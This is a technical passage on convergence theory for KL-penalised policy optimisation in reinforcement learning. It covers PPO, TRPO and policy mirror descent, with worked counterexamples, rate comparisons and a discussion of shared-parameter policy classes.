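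This is much stricter than requiring the policy to come close to the maximum of the penalised objective. For example, if two actions have rewards 1 and 0, and the old policy chooses the better one with probability 0.001, the exact update with η = 1 raises this probability to 0.0027. Leaving the policy unchanged keeps the objective within 0.0007 of its maximum, because the better action is so rare. But that action then has only 37% of its exact updated probability, so α is about 1. The term α/η is also about 1, which is the entire gap between the two rewards, so the bound is uninformative.

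An optimiser that stops early is most likely to fail in this way. As the previous section showed, an ordinary gradient step on softmax scores barely raises the score of a good action that the policy rarely chooses. Theorem A.5 assumes that PPO's gradient steps achieve some α, but Hsu and colleagues do not derive its value from the number of steps or the learning rate. Their theorem is therefore a guarantee for an optimiser of known accuracy, and someone still has to establish that accuracy for PPO.

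Barak and colleagues could do so in their own problem, which concerned functions that are hard to compute. They needed distributions that never put too much weight on any single input. The set of such distributions is convex. Projecting onto it means multiplying all the weights by a common factor and capping them at 1, so the only unknown is the factor. There are 2^n inputs of length n, too many to go through, so the algorithm estimates the factor from random samples. The proof shows that α is small if no weight falls below its exact value and the total excess is small.

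Errors also accumulate. With the best η, the bound becomes 2ρ√(α + KL(p ‖ π_0)/K), provided that this η still satisfies ηρ ≤ 1. More rounds reduce the second term under the root but not the first, so the bound never falls below 2ρ√α. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of 0.01 with ρ = 1 requires α to be below 0.000025 in every round. A given α does more harm when the step size is smaller, because each round makes less progress and the same error can cancel more of it.

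The proof uses the allowance only for the chosen comparator. If the best policy always takes one action, only that action's probability matters, so understating the others does no harm. The stricter definition is useful because the best action is unknown during training.

### The restatement for reinforcement learning

Theorem A.5 restates the result for the advantages in a state s. The first version compares the policies with a fixed optimal policy π*, and it follows directly from Theorem A.4. The second version, for constant η and finitely many actions, bounds a different quantity:

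(1/K) Σ_k ( max_a A_k(s, a) − E_{π_k}[A_k(s, ·)] )

The maximum is now inside the sum, so the comparator can be a different action in each round. In a bandit this makes no difference, because the same action always has the largest advantage. In general it makes the claim stronger than the proof supports, because a policy can do nearly as well as every fixed action and still do much worse than the best action in each round.

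A two-state example violates the printed bound. In state s, the action "stop" gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while "continue" leads to state t. In t, a good action gives 1, a bad one gives 0, and both end the episode. Episodes last at most two actions, so discounting can be ignored. The initial policy chooses each action in s with probability 0.5 and the good action in t with probability 0.001. The policy then receives exact updates with η = 0.01 in both states.

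At first stopping is better, because the policy would almost certainly not take the good action in t. That action reaches a probability of one half after about 690 rounds, and from then on continuing is better. By then the policy stops in s 94% of the time, and it needs roughly another 690 rounds to bring this back down to 50%. Over the 1,380 rounds, the average in the formula above is about 0.20. The printed bound, with ρ = 1 and α = 0, is 0.01 + log 2/13.8, or about 0.06.

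The fixed-comparator bound still holds. Over those 1,380 rounds, the average shortfall against always continuing is close to zero, because the policy gained as much by stopping in the early rounds as it lost by stopping in the later ones. The step from one state to long-run reward needs only this bound, with π* as the comparator, so the faulty restatement does not affect the convergence result.

### Two independent choices

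This bandit shows what can go wrong when the class is not closed under mixture. An action consists of two binary choices. The reward is 1 for (0,0), 0.9 for (1,1) and 0 if the choices differ. The policy makes the two choices independently, so its only parameters are the probabilities of choosing 0 on the first choice and on the second. Both start at 0.4.

This class contains the policy that always chooses (0,0) and the one that always chooses (1,1), but not their equal mixture. The two choices always agree in the mixture, but independent choices with the same probabilities would agree only half the time.

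Let x be the common probability of 0. If the second choice is 0 with probability x, then choosing 0 first earns x on average, and choosing 1 first earns 0.9(1 − x). At x = 0.4 these are 0.40 and 0.54, so each choice does better by moving towards 1 as long as the other stays near its present value. With β = 1 the penalised objective is strictly concave in the two probabilities. Its maximum is therefore unique and satisfies

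log( x_new/(1 − x_new) ) = log( x/(1 − x) ) + 1.9 x_new − 0.9

Solving this gives x_new of about 0.34. Further steps give 0.26, 0.16 and 0.08, and the policy converges to (1,1). The table compares this policy with one that can assign any probabilities to the four pairs, using the same starting point and step size.

| Steps | Independent: probability of (0,0) | Independent: average reward | Joint: probability of (0,0) | Joint: average reward |
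|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.484 | 0.160 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.507 | 0.242 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.565 | 0.308 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.835 | 0.419 | 0.934 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.898 | 0.522 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

Under the joint policy, each step multiplies the ratio of the probability of (0,0) to that of (1,1) by exp(0.1). The ratio starts at 0.16/0.36, so (0,0) becomes more likely than (1,1) after nine steps. The independent policy also improves at every step, but its average reward never exceeds 0.9 and its average shortfall stays above 0.1. If the bandit bound applied to this policy, the average shortfall would be below 0.02 after 100 steps.

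The first step shows where the proof fails. Let the comparator p be the policy that always chooses (0,0). Initially, KL(p ‖ π_0) is 1.833. Reweighting lowers it to 1.421, as it should, but the projection onto independent choices raises it to 2.149, above its initial value. Mixing a little of p into the projection would give a policy closer to the target, but that mixture is correlated and therefore outside the class.

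A step size η above about 8 would escape the trap if the objective were maximised exactly, because the penalty would be weak enough for the maximum to lie near (0,0). But the objective would also have a second peak near (1,1), and gradient ascent from the old policy would climb that one. Step sizes that large also violate the condition ηρ ≤ 1 in Theorem A.4.

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. If each choice belongs to a separate player and both receive the same reward, then (1,1) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that such common-reward games can have equilibria arbitrarily far below the best outcome. In the example here, if (1,1) gave only 0.1, a policy that started with x below 1/11 would still converge to (1,1) and lose 90% of the available reward.

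Results on learning in games are consistent with this. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* shows that when each agent's controller has its own parameters, every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient methods. At a strict equilibrium, such as (1,1), any player who changes strategy alone does worse. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, for a class of games that includes fully cooperative games.

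Hsu and colleagues list softmax policies over discrete actions as closed under mixture. This is true if every complete action has its own freely adjustable score. In the example, however, each binary choice has its own softmax, and the class of joint policies is not closed. Such policies are practical because ten independent binary choices require only 10 probabilities, while a policy that can represent every joint distribution over them requires 1,023.

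### Classes closed under reweighting

A convergence guarantee is also possible without projection if exponentially reweighting any policy in the class gives another policy in the class. The target is then its own projection, so the proof does not require the projection inequality. The comparator can lie outside the class, as long as its KL from the initial policy is finite.

Log-linear policies are the main example. In a given state, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(a)), where φ(a) is a feature vector and θ is the parameter vector. If the advantages are linear in the same features, so that A(a) = wᵀφ(a) plus a constant, then multiplying the probabilities by exp(ηA(a)) just changes θ to θ + ηw.

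In the three-action bandit, let the only feature be the reward, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. Each update adds η to the single parameter θ. Starting from the uniform policy at θ = 0, five steps with η = 1 give the best action a probability of 0.918, the same as if the policy could take any probabilities. Yet this class is not closed under mixture. It contains (0.048, 0.190, 0.762) and its mirror image (0.762, 0.190, 0.048), but not their equal mixture (0.405, 0.190, 0.405), because the only member that gives the first and third actions equal probability is the uniform policy.

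Unlike closure under mixture, closure under reweighting depends on the rewards as well as the class. The two independent choices illustrate this. Let u be 1 if the first choice is 0, and otherwise 0, and define v in the same way for the second choice. Independent policies with no zero probabilities are exactly the log-linear policies with features u and v. The reward is

0.9 − 0.9u − 0.9v + 1.9uv

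The product uv is not linear in u and v, so reweighting produces a correlated policy outside the class. If the reward were 0.5u + 0.5v, reweighting would keep the choices independent, and the algorithm would converge to the best pair within the same class. Adding uv as a third feature would also allow this convergence, because the class would then include every joint distribution with no zero probabilities. With several states, the advantages of every policy the algorithm reaches must be linear in the features, which is a strong requirement when states share parameters.

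Closure of this kind also rules out traps like (1,1). *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) shows that, under a regularity condition on the policies, a closure condition implies variational gradient dominance. This means that if no first-order move within the class improves a policy, that policy must be near the best in the class. At (1,1), no such move improves the independent policy, but the class contains a policy that earns 0.1 more.

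For neural networks, the reweighted policy will rarely lie exactly in the class, but a large enough network may come close. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai et al., 2019) bases its guarantee on this. The policy is proportional to exp(f/τ), where f is the output of a two-layer network and τ is a temperature, so the exact update only adds a multiple of the estimated action values to f/τ. The paper proves that wide enough networks can approximate this update closely enough for the reverse-KL version of PPO to approach the best policy at a rate of 1/√K.

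Hsu and colleagues cite that paper for convergence when the class is closed under mixture, but the paper's argument rests on approximate closure under reweighting. This difference affects the algorithm, in which Liu and colleagues fit the new f by least squares on actions drawn from the uniform initial policy instead of the current one. Rare actions therefore count as much as common ones in the fit, which helps keep their probabilities from falling far below those given by the exact update.

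## Convergence rates when every state has its own action probabilities

A tabular policy has separate, freely chosen action probabilities in every state, so the KL-penalised update is exponential reweighting with no projection. The previous section bounded how far such a policy falls short of a fixed comparator in a single state. The performance difference lemma turns these per-state bounds into a bound on long-run reward.

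With a constant step size η, the gap to the best policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of updates. If η grows, the gap can shrink by a constant factor at every update. These results assume finitely many states and actions and exact advantages. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so discounted values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ).

### The performance difference lemma

For any two policies π and π′,

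J(π) − J(π′) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A_π′(s, a)

Here d_π(s) is the share of discounted time that π spends in state s, so the shares sum to 1. This is the identity from which the derivation of TRPO starts, with visit counts rewritten as shares. The proof adds and subtracts the values of π′ along a run of π:

1. Let the run pass through states s_0, s_1, … with rewards r_0, r_1, … The sum Σ_t γ^t [γV_π′(s_{t+1}) − V_π′(s_t)] equals −V_π′(s_0), because neighbouring terms cancel and γ^t V_π′(s_t) tends to zero.
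2. Adding the rewards to both sides gives Σ_t γ^t r_t − V_π′(s_0) = Σ_t γ^t [r_t + γV_π′(s_{t+1}) − V_π′(s_t)].
3. Given s_t and a_t, the average of r_t + γV_π′(s_{t+1}) is Q_π′(s_t, a_t), so the bracket averages A_π′(s_t, a_t).
4. Averaging over runs of π turns the left side into J(π) − J(π′). Grouping the terms on the right by state and action gives the lemma.

The two policies need not be close to each other.

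### From regret in each state to long-run reward

Now take the optimal policy π* for π and the current policy π_k for π′, and write d* for the visit shares of π*:

J(π*) − J(π_k) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d*(s) E_{π*}[A_k(s, ·)]

A_k averages to zero under π_k, so E_{π*}[A_k(s, ·)] is the per-state shortfall from the previous section. The weights d*(s) come from the optimal policy and stay fixed throughout training, so we can average over rounds within each state and then combine the states. If the weights changed between rounds, a state could have its largest weight in the rounds when its shortfall was largest.

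The per-state bound was 2ρ√(log|A|/K), where ρ is the largest absolute advantage, which is at most 1/(1−γ). Hence

average of J(π*) − J(π_k) ≤ (2/(1−γ)²) √(log|A|/K)

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the lemma, because the policy can repeat a mistake for about 1/(1−γ) steps. The other comes from the size of the advantages.

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a rate with the same dependence on γ and K. Their step size is proportional to (1−γ)/√(k+1), and the bound covers the final policy in every state. Replacing the KL penalty with squared Euclidean distance multiplies their bound by √|A|.

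### Why the lack of concavity does no harm

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* illustrates the lack of concavity with a small example, in which the policy earns a reward of 1 only if it moves on from state s and then takes the right action in state t. If the probabilities of these two actions are x and y, the expected reward is xy, ignoring discounting. This is 9/16 at x = y = 3/4 and 1/16 at x = y = 1/4. At the midpoint, x = y = 1/2, it is 1/4, but a concave function would be at least 5/16 there, the average of the other two values.

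The usual proof needs concavity for only one inequality, which is that the gap to the optimum is no larger than the gradient predicts. That inequality fails here. At x = y = 1/4 the true gap is 0.9375, but the gradient predicts

y(1 − x) + x(1 − y) = 0.375

The second term is too small because the gradient weights state t by the probability that the current policy reaches it, which is 1/4. The optimal policy always reaches t, so the lemma gives t a weight of 1 and yields the exact gap, y(1 − x) + (1 − y) = 0.9375.

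The algorithm doesn't need the right weights, because they do not affect the update when every state has its own probabilities. It therefore produces the same policies as mirror descent with the fixed weights d*. (When states share parameters, the weights do affect the update, and this argument no longer holds.) *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) calls the underlying property "generalized monotonicity" and uses it in place of convexity.

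### Exact TRPO and a rival without an anchor

Neu and colleagues showed that the exact, penalised version of TRPO is identical to MDP-E, an algorithm that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour published in 2009 with a regret bound. They used that bound to conclude that exact TRPO converges to the optimal policy. The original TRPO paper had claimed only that no update makes the policy worse.

Neu and colleagues worked with average reward per step and assumed that every policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, though they noted that their conclusions carry over to discounted rewards. They gave no rate, as Shani and colleagues point out. A regret bound like the one above also leaves a remainder proportional to η if η stays fixed. The next subsection gives the further argument needed to rule out that remainder.

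Neu and colleagues were less confident about A3C, a 2016 algorithm that rewards the new policy's entropy but does not penalise its distance from the old policy. The exact maximiser of its objective is proportional to exp(ηA_k), which does not include the old policy's probabilities, so advantages from earlier rounds do not accumulate. They warned that gradient steps on this objective may never converge because it changes from round to round.

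They did not prove that this happens. If no state can occur twice in an episode, exact maximisation with a fixed η settles, starting with the last states and working backwards, so the method could cycle endlessly only if states can recur. In their grid-world experiment, with η growing in proportion to the round number, the method did about as well as a variant with a convergence guarantee, and both did slightly better than the mirror-descent algorithms. The case against A3C's objective is therefore mainly theoretical.

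### The 1/K rate for exact advantages

The bound proportional to 1/√K holds even when payoffs change arbitrarily, but advantages change only when the policy does, and exact updates always improve the policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* uses these facts to prove a faster rate for natural policy gradient, which is the same as the KL-regularised update for tabular softmax policies.

With no projection, the reweighting identity from the previous section becomes, for each state,

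η E_{π*}[A_k] = KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1}) + log Z_k

The KL terms cancel when summed over rounds, so the only difficulty is log Z_k. The earlier proof bounded it by η²ρ² in every round. The faster proof bounds it by the improvement in the policy:

1. In every state log Z_k equals KL(π_k ‖ π_{k+1}), so it is never negative.
2. The new policy satisfies η E_{π_{k+1}}[A_k] = KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) + log Z_k, which is at least log Z_k. By the performance difference lemma, π_{k+1} is therefore at least as good as π_k from every starting state.
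3. Suppose that episodes start in states drawn from d*, and let V_k(d*) be the average value of π_k over these starts. The first step of each episode alone gives state s a visit share of at least (1−γ)d*(s). The lemma then gives Σ_s d*(s) log Z_k(s) ≤ η [V_{k+1}(d*) − V_k(d*)].
4. Substituting this into the formula for J(π*) − J(π_k) leaves a difference of KL terms and a difference of values. Both cancel in pairs when summed.

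From a uniform initial policy, the KL terms contribute at most log|A| and the values at most 1/(1−γ). The result is

J(π*) − J(π_K) ≤ log|A| / ((1−γ)ηK) + 1/((1−γ)²K)

(The paper's step size is 1−γ times the η used here.) The proof uses monotone improvement both to bound log Z_k and to show that the last policy is at least as good as the average one, so the bound applies to the policy that training returns. The bound holds for arbitrarily large η and does not depend on the number of states. Once η is at least (1−γ) log|A|, the bound is at most 2/((1−γ)²K), whatever the number of actions.

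With γ = 0.9 and ten actions, log|A| ≈ 2.303 and no policy's value can exceed 10. If η = 1, the first term is 2.303/(0.1K) ≈ 23/K and the second is 100/K, so K must be at least 1,231 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. This minimum falls only to 1,024 when η = 10, and rises to 3,303 when η = 0.1. The 1/√K bound needs about 9.2 million updates for the same guarantee, even with its best η.

For any one problem, even a constant η eventually does better than 1/K. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) proves that after some threshold the error falls geometrically, meaning by at least a constant factor per update. A bandit with two actions shows how both rates can be right. If the rewards differ by Δ and the initial policy is uniform, the shortfall after k updates is

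Δ / (1 + exp(ηΔk))

For a fixed Δ, the shortfall falls exponentially in k. But for any given k, a bandit with Δ ≈ 1.28/(ηk) still has a shortfall of about 0.28/(ηk). With constant η, a bound that covers every Δ therefore cannot decrease faster than 1/k.

### Geometric rates from larger steps

The update is slow to separate actions with similar values only because η is limited. As η grows, the update approaches policy iteration, the classical method that switches to the action with the highest Q_k in every state. *On Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (2020) proved geometric convergence when the algorithm searches for the best step size in each round, with no upper limit on that size.

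Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, made the link exact. Let gap_k be the largest difference between the optimal value and the value of π_k in any state, and let g be a greedy policy for Q_k. Their proof has three ingredients:

- Monotone improvement means that the value of π_{k+1} in a state is at least the average of Q_k under π_{k+1}.
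- Q_k is within γ · gap_k of the optimal action values, because the two differ only from the next step onwards.
- The single-state inequality behind the fast bandit bound, with g as the comparator, limits what π_{k+1} loses against g to KL(g ‖ π_k)/η_k.

Together they give

gap_{k+1} ≤ γ · gap_k + max_s KL(g ‖ π_k)/η_k

The first term is the rate of policy iteration, and the second comes from the KL penalty. If η_k is large enough to keep the second term below γ^{2(k+1)}, the gap after K updates is at most 2γ^K/(1−γ). In the numerical example, 51 updates guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, compared with 44 for policy iteration.

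The steps needed are very large. From a uniform policy over ten actions, the first η must be at least 2.303/0.81 ≈ 2.8. By the 51st update, a state whose greedy action still has probability 0.5 would need an η of about 32,000, which makes the new policy almost greedy. A state where the policy already takes the greedy action almost every time needs a much smaller η, because its KL to the greedy policy is close to zero.

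Johnson and colleagues also proved that no choice of step sizes can improve on this rate early in training. For any n, they constructed problems with 2n + 1 states in which the gap after k < n updates is at least ½γ^k times the initial gap. They proved that the KL version can require step sizes that depend on the current policy in this way to match the γ^k rate. So with exact advantages, the KL penalty gives no faster guarantee than policy iteration. It is kept because policy iteration is unstable when the advantages are estimated.

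Using step sizes fixed in advance, an earlier paper, *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), proved a 1/K rate for constant steps and a geometric rate for steps η_0/γ^k. In the geometric case, each update multiplies the bound by 1 − (1−γ)/D, where D is the largest ratio, across states, of the optimal policy's share of visits to a state to the probability of starting there. Suppose there are 100 equally likely starting states and the optimal policy moves at once to one of them and stays. With γ = 0.9, D is about 90 and the factor is 0.9989, compared with 0.9 when D = 1. Lan had already obtained a geometric rate by adding an adaptive perturbation term to the update.

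### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) obtains the same γ^K rate without fully evaluating each policy, using temporal-difference updates, which revise the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. For undiscounted total reward, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* proves a geometric rate if each step size is larger than the last by a factor of ϑ/(ϑ − 1), where ϑ is a mismatch ratio similar to D. Choosing these step sizes requires knowing ϑ, which depends on the optimal policy. Constant step sizes avoid this requirement but give slower convergence.

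*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a 1/K rate with constant step sizes and a geometric rate with restarts, where each restart halves the bound on the optimality gap. It also bounds the divergence between the final policy and the optimal one. In *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, Arda and Eryilmaz (2026) prove a geometric rate for the average-reward setting. They show that this rate is tight in the worst case, although convergence can become faster than geometric.

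A bound on value does not by itself show that the policy converges, because the policy could keep shifting probability between equally good actions. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (2026) bounds the distance between each optimal action's probability and its limit. The bound includes the sum of all future value gaps, which is finite because the gaps eventually shrink at a geometric rate. A 1/K rate would not be fast enough to guarantee a finite sum.

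The table gives the main rates for exact updates.

| Result | Step sizes | Gap after K updates |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in each state | constant, chosen for K | average at most 2√(log\|A\|/K)/(1−γ)² |
| Shani and colleagues | shrinking as 1/√k | order 1/((1−γ)²√K) |
| *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* | any constant η | log\|A\|/((1−γ)ηK) + 1/((1−γ)²K) |
| *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* | constant | order 1/K |
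| *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* | η_0/γ^k | geometric, factor 1 − (1−γ)/D |
| Lan | with an adaptive perturbation | geometric |
| Johnson and colleagues | adapted to the current policy | 2γ^K/(1−γ) |
| *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* | adapted to the current policy | order γ^K, plus evaluation error |
| *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* | growing, undiscounted reward | geometric |
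| *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* | constant, with restarts | geometric |
| Arda and Eryilmaz | average reward | geometric |

### How slow the plain softmax gradient can be

Plain policy gradient on softmax scores also converges to the optimal policy with exact gradients. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves this for small step sizes if every state can be a starting state. The theorem gives no rate, and the paper conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

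A bandit with two actions shows how much the small gradients described earlier slow learning. Let p be the probability of the better action, and let the rewards differ by 1. The KL update adds η to the difference between the two scores, while the plain gradient adds only 2ηp(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1. With η = 1, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 7 KL updates and about 500 plain gradient steps. The plain gradient slows down again near the optimum, and *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that its gap eventually shrinks no faster than 1/k. The paper also shows that adapting the step size restores a geometric rate.

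With several states, an action can look bad until the policy has learned what to do later, and its probability falls in the meantime. In the earlier example, "stop" earns 0.5 and "continue" leads to a state where the policy takes the good action with probability 0.001. With η = 1, the KL update needs about 7 rounds to learn the good action and another 7 to restore the probability that "continue" lost. If episodes start equally often in each state, the plain gradient needs about 1,000 rounds for each of these steps.

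*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the optimal action's probability never falls all the way to zero. But it can become small enough to matter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of steps is at least

(1/η) |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

for some constant c > 0, where |S| is the number of states. Here the exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ). This holds with exact gradients, a reasonable initial policy and starting states that make exploration easy. By contrast, the KL update needs at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps for a gap of ε on the same problems, once η is at least (1−γ) log|A|.

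Rarely visited states can slow policy gradient as much as small action probabilities can. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where one of the four actions moves forward and the other three move back. If the policy moves forward less than a quarter of the time, it almost never reaches the end. For H = 600, the gradient with respect to the action probabilities is then smaller than 10^(−71), though the policy is far from optimal. The KL update uses exact advantages in every state, however rarely the policy visits it, and brings the optimality gap down to 1 in at most about 720,000 steps.

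*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* points out that this benefit comes mostly from weighting each state's penalty by the same visit frequency that appears in the gradient, so that the two cancel, rather than from the KL itself. Squared Euclidean distance with this weighting gives the same 1/K and geometric rates as the KL. Projected gradient steps on the action probabilities lack the weighting, and the paper's bound for them is 128|S||A|D²/((1−γ)⁵K). With ten states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, that is at least 1.28 billion/K, against 123/K for the KL update with η = 1. The KL itself helps in the 1/√K bound of Shani and colleagues, where it avoids a factor of √|A|. With ten actions, this cuts the number of updates needed to guarantee a given accuracy tenfold.

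## When states share parameters

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so a change that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another. The bounds for tabular policies do not account for this because they treat each state as a separate problem. Closure under mixture does not solve this problem by itself. Results that cover shared parameters add an assumption, usually that one change of parameters can improve the policy in all the important states at once.

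### Three ways to mix two policies

Take the earlier problem of stopping or continuing, but let a single parameter p set the action probabilities in both states. Episodes start in state s. Action L ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, and action R leads to state t. In t, R gives a reward of 1, L gives nothing, and both end the episode. The policy chooses R with probability p in either state, so its expected reward is

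J(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p²

Always choosing R is best and earns 1. Always choosing L earns 0.5. There are several ways to mix these two policies in equal parts:

- Pick one of them at random before each episode and follow it throughout. This earns 0.75, the average of the two rewards.
- Average their action probabilities with the same weight in every state. This gives p = 0.5 in both states and earns only 0.5.
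- Average their action probabilities with a weight that depends on the state. For example, equal weights in s and full weight on "always R" in t earn 0.75.

The first and last results agree because, when a coin toss decides the policy for the whole episode, only "always R" reaches t, so R is the only action taken there. In general, mixing once per episode gives the same expected return as mixing state by state, provided each policy's weight in a state is proportional to how often it reaches that state.

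The convergence proofs use different kinds of mixing. A regret bound concerns mixing once per episode, because the average reward of K policies is the expected reward from picking one of them at random for each episode. The policy class need not contain that mixture. Conservative policy iteration and the theorems on convex classes described below use one mixing weight for all states. Applying the projection argument behind the single-state bound separately in every state requires a class closed under mixing with weights that can vary by state.

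Closure under mixtures whose weights can vary by state is a severe requirement. The weights may be 0 or 1, so the class must contain a policy that copies one member in some states and another member everywhere else. With finitely many states, repeated copying produces every combination of the members' action distributions. The choice in one state then does not restrict the choices in the others, so the states do not really share parameters.

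The class in the example is closed under mixing with one weight for all states, because a weighted average of two values of p is another value of p. It is not closed under state-by-state mixing, because it contains no policy with different probabilities in s and t.

### Why one weight for all states is not enough

In state s, R is worth p, the expected reward from t, and L is worth 0.5. In t, R is worth 1 more than L, but the current policy reaches t in only a fraction p of episodes. If the new policy chooses R with probability x, the surrogate is therefore x(p − 0.5) + px, plus a constant. The penalty is the KL between the new and old action probabilities, multiplied by (1 + p)/η, because an episode visits 1 + p states on average. Setting the derivative to zero gives

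log( x/(1 − x) ) = log( p/(1 − p) ) + η(2p − 0.5)/(1 + p)

If p is below 0.25, the last term is negative and the update lowers p. This makes the term more negative at the next update, so p falls towards 0 and the expected reward tends to 0.5. This happens for every step size η, which changes only how fast p falls. With η = 1 and a start at p = 0.2, ten updates bring p down to 0.022. If s and t have separate probabilities, ten updates from the same start raise the expected reward to 0.915.

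The projection inequality still holds for the shared class, as a sum over states weighted by how often the current policy visits each one. But the performance difference lemma weights states by how often the best policy visits them. At p = 0.2, the average advantage of the best policy's action is −0.24 in s and 0.8 in t. The best policy visits each state once per episode, so its return is higher than the current policy's by −0.24 + 0.8 = 0.56. The current policy reaches t in only a fifth of episodes, so its weights give −0.24 + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.08. With these weights the best policy appears worse than the current one, so the update moves away from it.

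The weights determine the direction of the update here, although they have no effect on the update for tabular policies. If the weights were the best policy's visits, the surrogate would be x(p + 0.5), and the update would raise p from any positive starting value.

Hsu and colleagues give their bound for one state at a time, with an allowance α for an inexact projection. The shared update needs an α too large for the bound to be useful. With η = 1 and p = 0.2, the exact update in t would raise the probability of R to 0.405, while the shared update lowers it to 0.187. So α must be at least log(0.405/0.187), about 0.77, and the bound on the average shortfall in t then exceeds 0.77.

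### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration mixes policies with one weight for all states. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy π and estimate the advantages in the states it visits.
2. Look for a policy π′ whose actions have the highest average advantage over those visits. A classifier, trained to predict good actions from states, does this approximately.
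3. Replace π with (1 − α)π + απ′, with α small enough to guarantee an improvement.

The average advantage of the mixture is exactly α times that of π′. Mixing also changes which states the policy visits, but this affects the reward only by order α², so a small enough α is safe. The algorithm stops when it cannot find a π′ with a worthwhile average advantage.

In the two-state example, the result depends on which policies the classifier can represent. If π′ must also use one probability for both states, its average advantage at p = 0.2 is highest when it always chooses L, and the algorithm gets stuck in the same way. If π′ can choose L in s and R in t, the mixture first improves in t, which later makes continuing from s worthwhile.

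Scherrer and Geist (2018), in *Policy Search*, suggest that the algorithm has not been widely used because its implementation is somewhat complex. The mixture also grows with every round because it includes all the earlier policies.

### A guarantee for local optima

Scherrer and Geist's main theorem extends this kind of guarantee to any method that finds a local optimum in a convex policy class, which is one that contains every mixture of its policies that uses the same weight in every state. They call π an ε-local optimum if, for every π′ in the class, the expected reward of the mixture (1 − α)π + απ′ increases with α at a rate of at most ε at α = 0. Without convexity, these mixtures might lie outside the class.

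The theorem applies to the KL-penalised update because the penalty has zero gradient at the old policy. If a policy gives every action positive probability and the update leaves it unchanged, it must be a local optimum with ε = 0.

Let n_π(s) be the discounted number of visits to s per episode under π, and n_*(s) the same number for the best of all policies. Training episodes start in state s with probability ν(s), which may differ from the starting distribution that matters in the end. In terms of visits, the theorem states that

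J(π*) − J(π) ≤ max_s [ n_*(s)/ν(s) ] × (G + ε)

The ratio is a mismatch coefficient. It is large if the best policy often visits a state where training rarely starts. The other term, G, is the greedy complexity of the class:

G = max_π min_π′ Σ_s n_π(s) [ max_a Q_π(s, a) − Σ_a π′(a|s) Q_π(s, a) ]

Both π and π′ range over the class. For a given π, the ideal improvement takes the best action in every state. The minimum finds the member that comes closest to this ideal, and G is the remaining loss for the worst π. (Scherrer and Geist use shares of visits instead of numbers, which brings out the factors of 1/(1−γ).)

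The proof has four steps:

1. The initial rate of improvement towards π′ is Σ_s n_π(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s, a). At an ε-local optimum this is at most ε for every π′ in the class.
2. Choosing the best action separately in each state adds at most G, so Σ_s n_π(s) max_a A_π(s, a) ≤ G + ε.
3. The best action's advantage is never negative. Replacing n_π by n_* therefore multiplies the sum by at most the largest ratio n_*(s)/n_π(s). Counting only the first state of each episode shows that n_π(s) ≥ ν(s).
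4. By the performance difference lemma, the sum weighted by n_* is at least as large as the gap J(π*) − J(π).

In the two-state example, let some training episodes start in t while the aim is still to do well from s. The table gives the bound for exact local optima (ε = 0).

| Training episodes that start in t | Mismatch | G | Bound on the gap | Can p converge to 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.25 | none | yes |
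| 20% | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | yes |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | no |

The bound is weak here. No policy can fall short by more than 0.5625 in this problem, so a bound of 1.5 is uninformative. Even in the last row, where every update raises p and training reaches the best policy, the theorem guarantees an expected reward of only 0.5. But the mismatch coefficient does point to the right remedy, which is to start more training episodes in t. Once more than a third start there, the trap disappears because the policy gets enough experience of the state in which R is rewarded.

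Scherrer and Geist therefore recommend starting training in states that a good policy visits. A domain expert may know which states these are, or an existing controller can supply them.

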